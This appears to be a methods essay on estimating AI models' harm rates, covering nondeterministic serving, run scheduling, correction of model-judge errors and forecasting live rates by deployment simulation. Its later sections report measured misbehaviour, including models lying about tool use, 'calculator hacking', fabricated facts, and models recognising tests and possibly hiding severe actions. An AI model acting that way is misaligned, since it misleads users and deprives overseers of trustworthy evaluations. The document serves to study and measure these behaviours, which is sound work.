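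Later measurements found larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues added an eleventh request to a server already processing ten. Throughput was 931 tokens per second if the new request could use the normal calculations, but 415 if it needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower method. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks, and rolls it back whenever the recheck disagrees. More than half of requests never need a rollback.

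Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that batch-invariant calculations could cut throughput by up to 74 percent. Their system instead pads each batch to the same size while generating text, which lets it keep most of the fast calculations. It handled 15 to 324 percent more work than the batch-invariant approach.

An evaluator with a few thousand prompts can tolerate these slowdowns, but Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only on the same hardware and software, with the model split across chips in the same way. An evaluator who reaches the model through a company's interface can't change how the server does its arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that reusing cached work on the opening part of a prompt can also change the response, and notes that SGLang's published slowdown comes from tests with that cache switched off. It also cites an earlier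 study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

Testing on a deterministic server also doesn't measure the expected rate. If the eight rare responses about Feynman had been harmful, a deterministic test would have recorded the prompt as always safe or always harmful, although the normal server would have given a harmful response 0.8 percent of the time. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing with the batch settings and calculations the company uses for its customers. Fixing the order of addition also has no effect on account limits, memory or updates.

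### Scheduling the runs

Most of the remaining protection comes from how the evaluator organises the test, and the simplest step is to run the prompts in random order. In the earlier pool, half the prompts are about drugs and half about weapons, with harm rates of 5 and 1 percent. If a filter update halves both rates midway through the test, an evaluator who runs the drug prompts first gets an average of 2.75 percent, and one who runs the weapons prompts first gets 1.75 percent. In random order, the expected result is 2.25 percent, the average of the pool's rates before and after the update.

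Random order also lets the evaluator check for changes during the test. If nothing changed, every arrangement of the harmful responses is equally likely. With 12 harmful responses in 400 runs, a split between the two halves at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only 3.6 percent of the time. When comparing two versions of a model, the evaluator should mix their runs together, or a change in the service could be mistaken for a difference between the versions.

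Adaptive methods lose some of this protection. In the FAQ method of Wu and colleagues, earlier results determine which questions are likely to come next, so the evaluator can't shuffle the list in advance.

To limit interference, the evaluator can send each prompt in a new conversation with memory switched off, and from a new account if earlier prompts might trigger restrictions. The measured harm rate then applies to people without a history of harmful requests. Testing whether history matters requires a second design, as Aronow and colleagues point out. For example, the evaluator could send one random group of prompts from separate accounts and another from a single account, then compare the harm rates. The evaluator can test the effect of batch size the same way.

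Requesting a dated model version instead of "latest" prevents some updates. The provider may still change the filters or serving software behind the same name, so the evaluator should also log the time, account and any version information returned with each response.

Shared shocks require the evaluator to spread the runs over time, which the evaluator can do by sampling hours as well as prompts. The evaluator lists every hour in a test period of several weeks and, for each run, draws one prompt and one hour at random, both with replacement. An afternoon with a higher harm rate is then part of the fixed table. If there is no interference and the remaining noise is independent, the count of harmful responses is exactly binomial, as it was when the evaluator drew only prompts with replacement. The Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore valid for the average harm rate over that period.

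If it is only practical to test on a few days, the evaluator should draw the days at random and treat each as a cluster. The standard error is the standard deviation of the daily harm rates divided by the square root of the number of days. This captures whatever the runs on one day have in common, without an estimate of ρ. For the pool of 1,000, with a ρ of 0.01 between runs on the same day and none between days, the options compare as follows:

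| How the evaluator schedules 10,000 runs | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| All on one day | 1.10 |
| 1,000 on each of ten random days | 0.36 |
| Each run with a random prompt at a random hour | 0.14 |

With only ten daily rates, the 95 percent margin should be 2.26 standard errors, or about 0.8 points, instead of 1.96. Dividing a single day into hourly blocks wouldn't help, because anything that affects the whole day would affect every block.

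Sentinel prompts, a few fixed prompts that the evaluator repeats throughout the test outside the main sample, help to detect a change while the test is running. Prompts that sometimes fail make the best sentinels. In the pool of 1,000, the difference between good and bad days comes entirely from the 50 prompts that can fail, which do so 18 percent of the time on good days and 62 percent on bad ones. Running just those 50 each day would show the change as clearly as running all 1,000. Because the evaluator picked them for their tendency to fail, their results have to stay out of the estimated harm rate. The sentinels also have to bypass caches, which could keep returning the first day's answers.

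Sentinel results can stay stable even when the system has changed. A new filter for weapons requests won't affect sentinels about drugs, so the set should cover every major topic in the pool. If the sentinels reveal a lasting update halfway through, an average over the whole test mixes two systems, only one of which is still in service. The evaluator should then report the two periods separately and base the interval for the current system only on the runs made since the update.

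## Correcting for mistakes in judging harm

Even a well-designed sample gives an interval only for the rate at which the judge flags responses, which can be far from the harm rate.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1 percent of a pool of 20,000 prompts. The judge, another model, flags 90 percent of the harmful responses and 2 percent of the harmless ones, so it flags 0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 99, or 2.88 percent, of all responses. An evaluator who runs 10,000 of the prompts typically gets a 95 percent interval of about 2.65 to 3.11 percent. Running all 20,000 eliminates the sampling error, but the estimate is still 2.88 percent, almost three times the true rate.

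Most of this error comes from false flags, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. False flags add 1.98 percentage points to the measured rate, while missed harm removes only 0.10. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels sampled posts. If 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of all flags are false.

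Real safety judges can be much worse. The judges behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4 percent of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. At those error rates, a model with a true harm rate of 1 percent would appear to have a rate of 38 percent. Responses to jailbreaks are unusually hard to judge, and MLCommons chose to accept more false flags to miss less harm. It advises against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, and grades systems against a fixed reference instead.

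### Checking a random subsample

An evaluator can correct the judge's rate without knowing why the judge makes mistakes:

1. Run a random sample of n prompts from the pool of N, and have the judge label every response.
2. Draw m of those n responses at random and have people label them.
3. For each of the m responses, calculate d, the human label minus the judge's label. This is −1 for a false flag, +1 for missed harm, and 0 if the labels agree.
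4. Add the average d to the judge's rate for all n responses.

In the example, the judge flags 288 of 10,000 responses. Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 and find 20 false flags and one missed harmful response. The average d is −19/1,000, or −1.9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.88 − 1.90 = 0.98 percent.

This estimate is unbiased if the human labels are correct. The subsample's average d, averaged over all possible subsamples, equals the average d over all n responses. Adding that to the judge's rate cancels the judge's labels and leaves the rate that people would have found by labelling all n responses. That rate, averaged over all possible samples of prompts, equals the pool's harm rate. This holds for any judge, even one that flags responses at random.

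The variance has a part for each draw. If people labelled all n responses, it would be the usual (1 − n/N)S_h²/n, where S_h² is the variance of the human labels across the pool. Labelling only m of them adds the variance of the average d, so the total is

(1 − n/N)S_h²/n + (1 − m/n)S_d²/m,

where S_d² is the variance of d across the pool. The two parts simply add, as the sampling variance and the run variance did earlier.

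Here S_h² is 0.0099 and S_d² is 0.0204, which gives a standard error of 0.43 points and a 95 percent interval of 0.98 plus or minus 0.85 percent. In practice, the evaluator estimates both variances from the human labels. Nearly all the variance comes from the second draw, so running the other 10,000 prompts would hardly help. (This interval is for the recorded rate. For the expected rate, the evaluator should leave out the factor 1 − n/N, as before.)

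### Which responses people should label

The correction removes the bias, but in this example the evaluator would get a more precise estimate from the 1,000 human labels alone, which give a standard error of 0.31 points. The subsample contains about 20 false flags and only about 10 harmful responses, so the correction adds more noise than the judge's labels remove.

One remedy is to give the judge less weight. The estimate becomes the human rate in the subsample plus λ times the difference between the judge's rate in the full sample and its rate in the subsample. Setting λ to 1 gives the correction above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.31, which lowers the standard error to 0.26 points.

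Giving responses unequal chances of being chosen for human labelling helps much more. People could label all 288 flagged responses and a random 712 of the 9,712 unflagged ones. The evaluator then divides each d by that response's chance of being labelled, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, so a false flag counts once and a missed harmful response counts 13.6 times.

| How the evaluator uses 1,000 human labels | Standard error in points |
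|---|---|
| Judge's rate plus the average difference | 0.43 |
| Human labels only | 0.31 |
| Judge's labels weighted by λ = 0.31 | 0.26 |
| All flagged responses and 712 of the others | 0.13 |

With human labels alone, the evaluator would need about 4,400 of them to get a standard error of 0.13 points.

In the last design, the 712 responses that people check include none of the roughly ten harmful responses that the judge missed in the sample 47 percent of the time. The variance is then calculated as if the judge had missed nothing. The exact hypergeometric upper limit in that case is still 39 missed responses, which would raise the harm rate in the sample from 0.90 to 1.29 percent. If people check only the flagged responses, the evaluator can't estimate how many harmful responses the judge missed.

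The evaluator also has to finalize the judge before using the human labels. If someone rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit the 1,000 labelled responses, the judge will match human labels more often on those responses than it would on the rest, and the correction will be too small. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies the dependence that arises when the data used to train a predictor overlap with the data used to correct it. The simplest solution is to tune the judge on separate labels.

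### Other names for the correction

Survey statisticians have used this correction, which they call the difference estimator, since the 1970s. Here, the judge's labels serve as the predictions. Machine learning researchers have called it prediction-powered inference (PPI) since 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas for an average are identical, and that PPI++, the version with λ, is the survey statisticians' generalized regression estimator.

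PPI treats the responses as iid draws from a superpopulation and estimates the superpopulation's average, while survey statisticians treat the responses as fixed and need only random sampling and random labelling. The choice makes little difference to the margin of error when prompts are drawn individually at random. In the example, the iid version leaves out the finite population correction, which raises the standard error from 0.43 to 0.44 points. But the iid formula could be badly wrong if the evaluator drew whole families of prompts.

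Design-based supervised learning (DSL) falls in between. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed it for social scientists in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. DSL gives each document a corrected label, which is the prediction, plus (human label − prediction)/π if a person labelled the document, where π is the document's chance of being labelled. As with the difference estimator, bad predictions cause no bias as long as the labelling probabilities are known and above zero. However, the proof that the intervals are valid also assumes iid documents. For a harm rate, an evaluator can average the corrected labels and compute the interval from the two-part variance above instead.

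### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, uses the judge's error rates. Let r be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags (one minus its specificity). The judge's rate is then r × (harm rate) + f × (1 − harm rate), and solving for the harm rate gives

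(judge's rate − f)/(r − f).

In the example, this is (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2), or exactly 1 percent. But the evaluator has to estimate r and f from human labels. If harm is rare, the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a small error in f has a large effect. With 1,000 randomly chosen human labels, about 990 are for harmless responses and only ten for harmful ones. The variance formula for this method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard error of 0.55 points, the worst result so far. If the judge is poor, dividing by r − f magnifies the error further.

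The method is attractive because r and f might stay the same from one test to the next, which would let an evaluator reuse old human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate remains valid when the labelled set and the test have different harm rates, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI is biased in that situation.

The judge's error rates may well differ between the two sets of prompts, though. A judge rarely flags a plain refusal as harmful, but it may often flag a harmless answer about explosives. Suppose f is 2 percent on the test prompts, but the evaluator estimates it on an easier set, where it is 1 percent. The corrected harm rate is then 2.1 percent. If f were 3 percent on the other set, the corrected rate would be below zero. More labels from the other set would make the estimate of f on that set more precise, but they would not correct this error.

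Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates on a random subsample of the same content they are measuring. They apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the example f is more than two thirds of that rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, uses a judge that flags too much and presents the corrected violation rate only as a check on the main results.

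### Tests on model judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. For three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, they had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the votes. Each correction could use a random tenth of the real votes. They repeated this split 1,000 times and counted how often nominal 90 percent intervals contained the true win rate.

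| Method | Coverage | Average width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 0% to nearly 100% | not compared |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27 to 30 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 100% | 76 to 96 |

Lee and colleagues got more useful intervals from the sensitivity and specificity method on older Arena data. Their nominal 95 percent intervals had 95 to 99 percent coverage and were 18 to 27 points wide. Egami and colleagues tested DSL with 100 human labels per dataset. On a set of toxic comments, nominal 95 percent intervals from the language model's labels never contained the true rate, while DSL's contained it 94.8 percent of the time. For hate speech, the figures were 17.4 and 94.1 percent. But the language model was so inaccurate on toxicity that DSL was hardly more precise than the 100 human labels alone.

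Comparing two models is harder, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate based on uncorrected labels from Mistral Large, the judge. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval of −49 to −19. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true difference. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate in such a case.

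PPI fails in a similar way if the evaluator pools the human labels from two versions of a model instead of correcting each version separately. Suppose the judge overstates the harm rate by 1.9 points for the old version and by 0.9 points for the new one. Subtracting the same average error from both leaves the comparison wrong by one point, and Mozer shows that labelling more responses doesn't reduce this bias.

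A judge's labels still need correction even when its agreement score with people is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests on uncorrected labels and counted how often the tests found differences that didn't exist. For ratings on a scale, these false findings were most frequent at scores of 0.8 to 0.9 on several common agreement measures, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, false findings became less frequent as agreement rose but didn't disappear.

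Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI corrections to intervals and significance tests, and requires at least 15 randomly chosen human labels. That minimum is too low for rare harm, since at a rate of 1 percent, 15 random responses include no harmful ones 86 percent of the time. Arawjo also suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones is at least 0.2, and preferably 0.4. The squared correlation is 0.27 for the judge in the example. It would be about 0.01 for the MLCommons judges at a harm rate of 1 percent, so a random set of human labels would do about as well without those judges.

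These tests provide little evidence about harm rates near 1 percent. The true win rates in the study by Chen and colleagues were between 45 and 52 percent. Lee and colleagues simulated rates as low as zero and found good coverage, but they used 100 human-labelled examples of each kind. At a harm rate of 1 percent, finding 100 harmful responses would require labelling about 10,000 responses chosen at random.

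### When judges disagree

A model judge may label the same response differently on different runs, so the evaluator can store the first label for each response and use it throughout, as with the chatbot's outputs. If the judge's version or settings had changed, rerunning it only on the responses that people labelled would make the correction estimate the errors of a different judge from the one that labelled the rest.

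Averaging several runs of the judge can make the estimate more precise, but only if the judge's mistakes vary from run to run. In the example, averaging five runs with independent mistakes would cut S_d² from 0.0204 to 0.0042.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the sources of variation in judges' labels, using a framework called Total Evaluation Error. Three judges labelled 141 responses to safety prompts under five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repetitions of each combination, giving 50,760 labels. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9 percent of the variance, while the wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5 percent. Adding a second judge is therefore likely to help more than running the first one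 repeatedly.

The usual confidence interval omits the variance from the choice of judge and instructions. In Messing's safety test, the usual nominal 95 percent intervals had 80 percent coverage, compared with 93 percent for intervals that included this variance. Adding prompts makes the usual interval's coverage worse, because the interval shrinks while the error from the choice of judge stays the same.

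Messing's wider interval treats the judges as a sample of possible judges, so it covers the rate that such judges would report on average. If the judges all flag too much, that average is too high. Human labels on a random subsample correct this bias more directly. The corrected estimate is unbiased whichever judge the evaluator picks, and a poor choice only widens the interval. But the evaluator has to pick the judge in advance, since trying several and reporting the lowest corrected rate would bias the estimate again.

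### When people disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but human labellers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the sensitivity and specificity formula to the labellers. If they catch 95 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flag 0.5 percent of harmless ones, they will report a harm rate of about 1.4 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, and the corrected interval will cover 1.4 percent.

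If three people labelled each response and made mistakes independently, their majority verdict would give almost exactly 1 percent. Real mistakes aren't independent, because all three people can misread the same ambiguous response. Some questions may also have no correct answer. In one of Messing's datasets, nine people judged which country a text favoured, and their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

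The evaluator can still give the interval a definite meaning by fixing the labelling procedure in advance, such as a majority vote of three trained people following a published definition of harm. The interval then estimates the rate this procedure would find across the whole pool. Publishing how often the three disagreed, and on which responses, lets readers judge how much a different panel might change the result.

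## From the prompt pool to live deployment

A company deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know its harm rate in live use, but no prompt pool contains the requests users will make after release. Once the model is in use, the company can measure how far the pool's rate was from the live rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for several versions of GPT-5.

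### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then fix a grading prompt for each kind to be tracked.
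4. Use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's replies to real users.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harmful content (such as harassment or help with violence) and deception (such as lying about tool use). It covered about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

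Much of OpenAI's traffic was not eligible for the sample, which came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also excluded temporary chats, employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. These users and conversations had no chance of selection, so confidence intervals computed from the sample do not apply to them.

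The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best test of the method because the team finalized them before looking at the live results, though not entirely before the model's release. The team registered its first forecasts in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts in April, a day before anyone inspected the live data.

### What the random draw justifies

Every eligible message had the same chance of selection, the log is presumably far larger than the sample, and the new model wrote a fresh reply each time. The number of flagged replies is therefore close to binomial, even if the messages are similar, as long as the runs don't affect one another. An exact binomial interval then applies to the rate at which the grader would flag GPT-5.4's replies if every eligible message from the sampling period were run in the test environment.

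Williams and colleagues use the binomial distribution for something else, which is to score forecasts. If the grader flags K of N live replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N.

A lower score means the live count was more probable under the forecast. The formula treats live replies as independent trials, each flagged with probability p. It ignores sampling error in the forecast and anything that shifts many replies at once.

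To compare two forecasting methods, they take the difference in score for each kind of misbehaviour and calculate how often randomly changing the signs of these differences would give an average at least as favourable as the observed one. This test assumes each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. Nobody randomized the signs, and all 20 forecasts came from the same software, so the assumption doesn't follow from the sampling design.

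The error bars in the study's charts extend one standard error on each side of the estimate. Even if sampling error were the only source of error, bars of that length would miss the true value about a third of the time.

### Two forecasts and their intervals

The forecast for harassment was 36.5 flagged replies per 100,000, or about 73 flags in about 200,000 simulated replies. The exact 95 percent interval for a count of 73 is 57 to 92, or 29 to 46 per 100,000. The live rate was 63.4 per 100,000, with a margin of sampling error of only about 6 per 100,000 because it was based on some 700,000 conversations.

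In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, or about three flags, with an interval of 0.3 to 4.4. The live rate was 35.2, eight times the upper limit. At that rate, the simulation should have produced about 70 flags.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 live rate | GPT-5.4 forecast | 95% sampling interval | GPT-5.4 live rate |
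|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 29 to 46 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.4 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 112 to 144 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 179 to 218 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 11 to 22 | 15.9 |

(All rates are per 100,000 replies.)

The same calculation for all 20 behaviours gives nine intervals that miss the live rate, whereas nominal 95 percent intervals should miss about one. All nine still miss after allowing for sampling error in the live rates. The intervals are probably valid for the harm rate in the prompt pool, which is a different quantity from the live rate.

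The forecasts are still useful. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no statistic on GPT-5.2 alone could have shown. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast over several releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

However, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well as the simulation. This forecast scored better on nine of the 20 behaviours and slightly better on average. The simulation scored better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before the release which behaviours those will be, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the ones that changed most.

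### The test environment and the change of prompts

Two things can separate the forecast from the live rate. The test environment may differ from the real service, or people may send the new model different messages. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the test environment on messages that users had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. The ratio of the live rate to the forecast is then a product:

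(live rate ÷ simulated rate on GPT-5.4's messages) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's messages ÷ simulated rate on GPT-5.2's messages).

In the first ratio only the environment changes, and in the second only the messages do. The two errors can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Sampling ten times as many messages would have made the interval much narrower without correcting the error.

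A company can look for this kind of error before a release by running the current model in the test environment and comparing the result with its known live rate. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 in the simulation and 56.0 in live use. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by 56.0/37.6 would have raised it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the later live rate of 63.4.

The comparison is more useful for warning that a forecast may be wrong than for correcting it. The correction assumes that the environment distorts both models in the same way, and it improves the forecast for only four of the nine kinds of harmful content for which the study gives all the necessary figures. For sexual content it makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the live rate was 110.

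Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge was given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulating model had a copy of the original code, the record of the original session, past tool responses and read-only network access, that rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. The judge couldn't tell the sessions apart, but misbehaviour could still be more common in one kind of session than in the other.

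Even for chat, the simulation replaces only one reply. The earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, and a user who had been talking to the new model might have written something else. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Drift within a single deployment

The messages for the GPT-5.4 forecast came from December 11 to January 31, which included the winter holidays. The live measurement covered two weeks in March. Williams and colleagues compared how much each behaviour's rate changed from week to week under one model with how much it changed from one model to the next. For a typical behaviour, the weekly variation was larger. The change of model mattered more only for the behaviours that varied most, about a quarter of them.

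Some of this variation is noise. Spread over seven and a half weeks, 200,000 conversations come to about 27,000 a week. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce two or three flags a week, so a jump from two to four could easily be chance. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so changes in the users may not explain the rest of the variation.

The remainder is a shock shared by messages from the same weeks, so sampling more messages from those weeks doesn't average it out. A company that wants a rate for the year should sample messages from weeks throughout the year.

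In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how user prompts change. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, and divided the English prompts into 12 periods. Their main measure compares two sets of text, with scores closer to 0 meaning a greater difference. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. Expanding into new countries may therefore change a company's traffic more than a year of use would.

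These numbers don't measure how much a harm rate would change, because Seegmiller and Preum tested how well models trained on one group's prompts served another group, not how often the models caused harm. The effect on the harm rate depends on what the new topics are, so a small shift toward questions about poison can double it, while a large shift toward recipes and spreadsheets can leave it unchanged.

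### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this had already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. This is another environment error for the interval, because a prompt's outcome in use may differ from its outcome in the test, and the evaluator sees only the test outcome.

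Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| | Real traffic | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
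|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The separate copy recognized ordinary tests of ability just as easily. Across all these traditional evaluations, it identified 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations as tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This shows that the cues were present, but not that the model acted on them.

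The near-perfect match between simulation and real traffic may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so OpenAI cautions that the last figure isn't directly comparable. OpenAI gives more weight to a test in which a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. The card also reports nearly identical rates of reasoning about grading or monitoring in real and simulated traffic.

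In that simulation, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73 on the same tasks. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, and Astra still has about 57 percent fewer flags when we exclude every task on which either model showed awareness of being tested. But Astra's absolute rate of 0.063 percent is less certain. It showed awareness in about 5,200 tasks, and if it had hidden a severe action in just 1 percent of those, the true count would be 86 instead of 34. It could also have noticed the test without saying so in its reasoning.

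### A fixed public pool

Evaluators who can't sample a company's private logs can use WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. WildChat is a prompt pool in the strict sense, a finite list that anyone can download.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each, and compared the flagged rates with those in live use. If the grader flags 50 of the 100,000 replies, the standard error is 7.1 per 100,000 before the finite population correction. Because the sample is a tenth of the pool, the correction multiplies this by √0.9, which gives 6.7. The 95 percent margin of error shrinks from 13.9 to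 13.1 per 100,000.

That gain is trivial compared with the gap between the pool and live use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll put the average error for the same three models at a factor of roughly 3. If a forecast of 50 is off by a factor of 2.44, the live rate is either 20 or 122. Running all million conversations would eliminate the sampling error in the recorded rate but would not change this error.

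Some forecasts were also much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, so a forecast of 50 could mean a live rate anywhere from about 5 to 550. They report errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. One would expect this from the pool, because hardly anyone in 2023 was asking a chatbot to run software for an hour. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

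WildChat was more useful for comparisons. It correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would have the lower live rate of a given behaviour 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live rate, although none of the original conversations could have contained that behaviour.

### How rare a behaviour the sample can reveal

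Sheahan and Carroll say that 100,000 conversations can reveal behaviours with a rate of about 0.003 percent. By the rule of three, a behaviour that common has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in the sample.

A single flag in 100,000 replies gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate. The exact 95 percent interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. The interval also assumes that the grader recognizes the behaviour, and it applies only to conversations like those in WildChat.

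Williams and colleagues also use a threshold of about 0.003 percent, but for a different purpose, and its closeness to the WildChat figure is a coincidence. They wanted to be 95 percent sure of finding every new kind of misbehaviour with a rate above some threshold in about 700,000 live conversations. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their search would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. Under these assumptions, the threshold is 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 expected cases.

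OpenAI gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest frequency its simulation can be expected to measure. A sample of 200,000 messages would miss a behaviour that rare about 37 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the company would need about 600,000 messages.

### Extending the claim to live use

An evaluator with a confidence interval for a prompt pool can draw conclusions about live use in several ways, but each adds an assumption that the sampling design doesn't supply.

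The simplest improvement is to sample from the latest traffic. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, hoping to cover seasonal changes, and later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better. A large company loses no precision by doing this, since one week of its log can easily supply 200,000 messages. The method assumes that next month will resemble last week. That assumption is least likely to hold just after a release that gives the model new abilities, because people will try them.

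**Reweighting by use.** If the evaluator knows how common each kind of request is in live traffic, they can weight the pool's harm rates accordingly. Suppose that 2 percent of a sample of 100,000 prompts require tools and have a harm rate of 1 percent, while the others have a rate of 0.01 percent. The sample's overall rate is 0.03 percent, with a margin of about 0.01 points. If 20 percent of live requests require tools, the reweighted rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.21 percent, with a margin of about 0.09 points. The estimate is seven times higher and the margin eight times wider because the result now depends mostly on the 2,000 tool prompts. This calculation assumes that each kind of request has the same harm rate in the pool and in live use, but tool requests from 2023 may be very different from today's. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of request that are missing from the pool.

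Once the model is in service, the company can audit a random sample of its replies. The log of last week's replies is a fixed, complete list, so the exact interval applies to last week's live rate without any assumption about users or test environments. If the grader flags 63 of 100,000 replies drawn at random, the 95 percent interval is 48 to 81 per 100,000. Applying that interval to next week still requires an assumption, but a much smaller one, and regular audits show how much the rate usually changes from week to week.

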